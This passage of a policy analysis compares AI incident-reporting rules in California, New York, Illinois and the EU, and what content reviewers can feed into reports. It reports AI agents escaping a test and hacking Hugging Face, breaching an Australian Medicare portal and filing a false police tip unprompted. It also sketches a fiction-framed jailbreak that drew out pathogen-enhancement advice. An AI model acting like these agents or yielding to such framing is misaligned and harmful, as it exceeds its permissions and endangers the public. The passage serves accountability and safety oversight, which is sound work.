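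The developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Both deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, so the 24-hour requirement doesn't cover every imminent danger a reviewer might find.

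New York will use the same four triggers and a shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois also chose 72 hours, with reports going to its emergency management agency and attorney general (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of that law takes effect on the same day as New York's (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). At the federal level, companies are starting to adopt a self-regulatory framework from President Trump, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

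The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold for harm. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident covers a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

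The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for the requirement to report incidents "without undue delay". After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report to national authorities, normally within 15 days. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 will therefore have little effect before then. Even afterwards it won't cover most of what reviewers see, because an ordinary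 chatbot is not normally a high-risk system.

| Rule | Does it require harm? | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | For three of four triggers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or police or similar if urgent |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | For three of four triggers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services, or police or similar if urgent |
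| EU code of practice | Usually | 2 to 15 days | European AI Office |
| Article 73, in effect from December 2027 | Yes | 2 to 15 days | National authorities |

These rules can treat the same event differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI filed a report there, though Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it had to.

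A European Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about a later case, the RubyGems incident. The AI Office already knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and Euronews (2026) called such incidents the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules.

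If specialists disagree about whether a company had to report a hack of a well-known platform, a reviewer can't be expected to judge whether a chat is reportable. The reviewer should only have to describe what they saw, and a lawyer can compare it with the rules.

California may lower its threshold. After the hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In November the governor's office released recommendations that include more incident reporting and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The law has not changed yet.

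### Three observations under these rules

Suppose a reviewer notices that several users have asked a chatbot to correct mistakes in a fictional villain's notebook, and have used this to get it to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A biologist confirms that the answers are accurate and not available elsewhere, but nobody knows of an attack.

SB 53 names expert-level help with a biological weapon as a source of catastrophic risk, but the company has to report only once that risk has caused harm. The RAISE Act works the same way. Under the EU code, such help isn't a serious incident either unless it causes harm. But the code also requires companies to update the safety report they give the AI Office if they have reason to believe it no longer justifies accepting the model's risks. A reliable jailbreak for biological questions could well give them that reason. The AI Office might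 then learn of the jailbreak, though probably later than it would learn of an incident.

Suppose a reviewer finds a new kind of fraud, and an investigator learns that 300 people have each lost $2,000 to it. The total loss is $600,000, far below the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. The law also covers theft only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and here a fraudster was giving the instructions. In the EU, these losses might count as serious harm to property, but the AI Act doesn't say how large a loss has to be, so a cautious company would report the fraud within 15 days.

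Finally, suppose a user asks when a school's doors are unlocked and writes about killing people there. No one has been hurt, so the company has no incident to report under any of these rules, however worried the reviewer is. Even if an attack followed, California might not require a report. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people, far below SB 53's threshold, and a person fired the gun. Under the EU code, a death counts if the chatbot indirectly led to it, so the company might have ten days to report a similar attack in Europe.

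| Observation | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that gives dangerous biological advice | No | No | No incident report, but perhaps an updated safety report | No |
| New fraud with 300 victims | No | No | Perhaps, within 15 days | Only if a high-risk system was involved |
| User planning violence | No | No | Only if someone comes to serious harm | No |

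The biological jailbreak is the most dangerous of the three, and early warning would be most useful there because a government or another company could act before anyone used the instructions. It's odd that the state laws treat it as less urgent than a model that deceives its developer, since both are warnings of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

When a user is planning violence, a referral to the police matters more than an incident report. Giansante wrote in May 2026 that no clear legal framework in Canada required AI companies to alert the authorities about such users. Giansante called for enforceable duties, pointing out that banks must report suspected money laundering and health professionals must report patients they believe pose a serious threat. The comparison with doctors is imperfect, because a doctor has met the patient, while a reviewer may have read only a few pages of the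 user's text.

The chambers of commerce in Tumbler Ridge and nearby Prince George proposed banning children under 16 from using AI tools. The ban would not have affected Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18 at the time of the attack and at least 17 when OpenAI banned her account. It also wouldn't settle what a company should do about a dangerous adult.

### Reports that no law requires

A company can also share a reviewer's discovery voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement for its members to exchange safety information. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, attempts to access or manipulate models without permission, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

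The biological jailbreak fits this agreement well, but the fraud and the user planning violence probably don't. The agreement focuses narrowly on national security and public safety risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how companies implement and use the agreement.

Companies do share some leads about ordinary abuse, through the Forum or otherwise. For example, OpenAI gave Anthropic a tip about Kenya. Sharing is particularly useful when people move from one model to another. In the chikungunya case, the platform used a competitor's model for biology questions that Claude would refuse. If Anthropic described such a platform to the competitor, the competitor could search its own records for it.

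The AI Incident Database is public and accepts submissions from anyone about events that harmed people or nearly did. Most of its entries draw on news reports, so what a reviewer saw in a private chat will usually appear there only after a journalist finds out about it. This makes the database more useful for studying past failures than for early warning.

The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025. It lists 29 items of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory, so that governments can compare reports from different countries. The shared format also helps companies that might have to report the same event in California, New York and Brussels. But the framework doesn't require anyone to send a report, and it covers incidents, which reviewers rarely see.

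*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) instead proposes a system for reporting flaws, which are conditions that let an AI system violate a safety policy, whether or not they have hurt anyone. The system would include a standard report form, legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every company it may concern. The proposal was written with outside researchers in mind, but it suits reviewers at least as well, because a reviewer who has found a jailbreak can describe the flaw the same day, while it may take months to find out whether anyone misused the answers.

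If a government wants to hold companies accountable, it makes sense to require reports of serious harm and fine companies that don't send them. If it wants to learn about dangers early, it also needs reports of hazards and near misses, which people submit more readily when they don't expect to be punished. SB 53's preamble mentions emerging risks, but its reporting triggers mostly suit accountability.

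If the threshold is lowered, the duty to report should begin only after an analyst has confirmed that a pattern is real and dangerous. Otherwise governments would get too many reports. The 1,000 weekly pattern reports in the earlier example come to 52,000 a year from a single company, of which 208 would deserve action. An emergency office could read the 208 but not the 52,000. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, that California still has to decide how to sort the information it receives about incidents.

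### What a reviewer can fill in

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require an incident report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A reviewer can give the date of each conversation they read and write most of the plain statement. In the tenancy example, the reviewer's three-line note would almost be enough for that statement.

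The date of the incident is harder to establish, because the conversation that the reviewer opened is rarely the first, so an investigator has to search for earlier ones. The lawyer who has to explain why the incident qualifies also needs an investigator's findings. For example, SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, so someone would have to check whether the chatbot's instructions for the pathogen were already in a textbook.

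A report under the EU code covers much more, including the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the cause. A reviewer can describe what the user asked, what the model answered and how the user got around the safeguards. They may know which model answered if their screen shows it. Only an investigator can find out how many accounts were used in the same way, whether anyone was harmed, and how much the model contributed. Engineers then have to explain why the safeguards failed.

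Under the code, the company should also report patterns connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. It can look these up quickly if it has kept its reviewers' pattern reports. If it recorded only a label such as "fraud" or "no violation", it would have to reconstruct the patterns from conversations that it may have deleted after 30 days.

The company can file a report before it has every detail, because both state laws let a developer amend the report when it learns more. The company could send the reviewer's description and the analyst's first count within 72 hours, and add the number of victims later.

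### Two late reports

Two cases from 2026 show how long a report can take to reach the people affected. In both, an AI agent acted without anyone asking it to, so neither was misuse by a user.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

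In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so this was a near miss. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). An Associated Press timeline covers incidents involving OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as Anthropic (Ortutay, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, 2026).

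Both delays were far longer than the 15 days in SB 53 or the 72 hours in the RAISE Act. But neither case seems to have caused death or injury, so those laws probably would not have required a report even if they had applied. Their deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one has occurred. If Anthropic took 55 of the 60 days to notice the false tip and five to report it (an invented split), a 72-hour deadline would have shortened the delay by two days, while someone reading the agent's log on the fifth day would have shortened it by 50.

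Reviewers who handle users' chats would probably not have seen either case, since no user had done anything wrong. To find such cases, a company would need people or software to check what its own agents do on real websites, and a form for reporting anything strange. The report could be very short. A manager who read "Claude sent a murder tip to a real police site" would have known almost everything needed to call the Philadelphia police.

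### Privacy, lawsuits and help for attackers

People who confide in a chatbot may object to a company sending their conversations to a government, and reporting a pattern rarely requires it. A state office can understand the fake references from a description, the number of accounts and one invented example. The company should keep the real conversations until the investigation ends, in case it has to prove what happened, and limit who can open them. It has to identify a user only if that person seems about to hurt someone, and then it should give the name to the police, not the emergency office.

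The risk of lawsuits is a harder problem. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If an employee had predicted such a hack in a note a month earlier, the note would be strong evidence for the state. Reporting incidents can also invite scrutiny. Duball writes that Bonta's office had already sent OpenAI a subpoena as the company was disclosing more cases of agents behaving badly. A company's lawyers might tell reviewers to report worrying patterns by phone and write down as little as possible.

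That would be bad for everyone else, because a telephone call leaves no record for a second reviewer to find. The penalties for not reporting are also small, and a lawsuit over a disaster could cost far more. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the first fine would be less than 0.2% of revenue.

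The duty to report can also give companies a direct reason to discourage notes. New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A reviewer's note might start this period, even if the note then goes unread in a contractor's system for two weeks. To avoid missing the deadline, a company can have someone read the notes quickly or stop reviewers from writing them.

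Lawmakers could change this incentive by limiting how the notes can be used against the company. A regulator could not use a good-faith pattern report to increase a fine if the company had investigated it within, say, ten days. A court could still see the conversations, the classifier's flags and what the company did about them. Aviation has a similar arrangement for pilots. Victims would lose little, because the conversations usually show what happened. But a note may be the only proof that managers knew, so the protection should end if they ignored the warning.

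Reviewers need protection as well. SB 53 has a separate channel for reports from "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably leaves out a moderator who works for a contractor and happens to notice something. The moderator can still use the portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where anyone can report a critical safety incident confidentially. But the state only has to review reports from developers, so it can ignore the moderator's. By reporting, the moderator might also break a confidentiality agreement.

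The California and New York laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, which largely addresses some people's worry that the reports would teach criminals new tricks. The public will see only anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. SB 53 therefore doesn't give the public full visibility, as CalMatters (2025) notes. Secrecy also keeps the information from people who could use it to protect themselves. California can pass a report to its legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but the law doesn't mention other AI companies, whose models may have the same flaw.

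How much the company publishes should depend on who gains more from knowing. The fraudsters who put white text in references already know the trick, and letting agents can expose it by pasting the letter into a plain text editor, so the company should warn letting agents as soon as it understands the pattern. Publishing the biological jailbreak could help an attacker a great deal without helping the public protect itself. The company should therefore share the exact wording only with other developers who can test their models against it. If it reports the jailbreak to a government, it should leave the wording out of the "short and plain statement".
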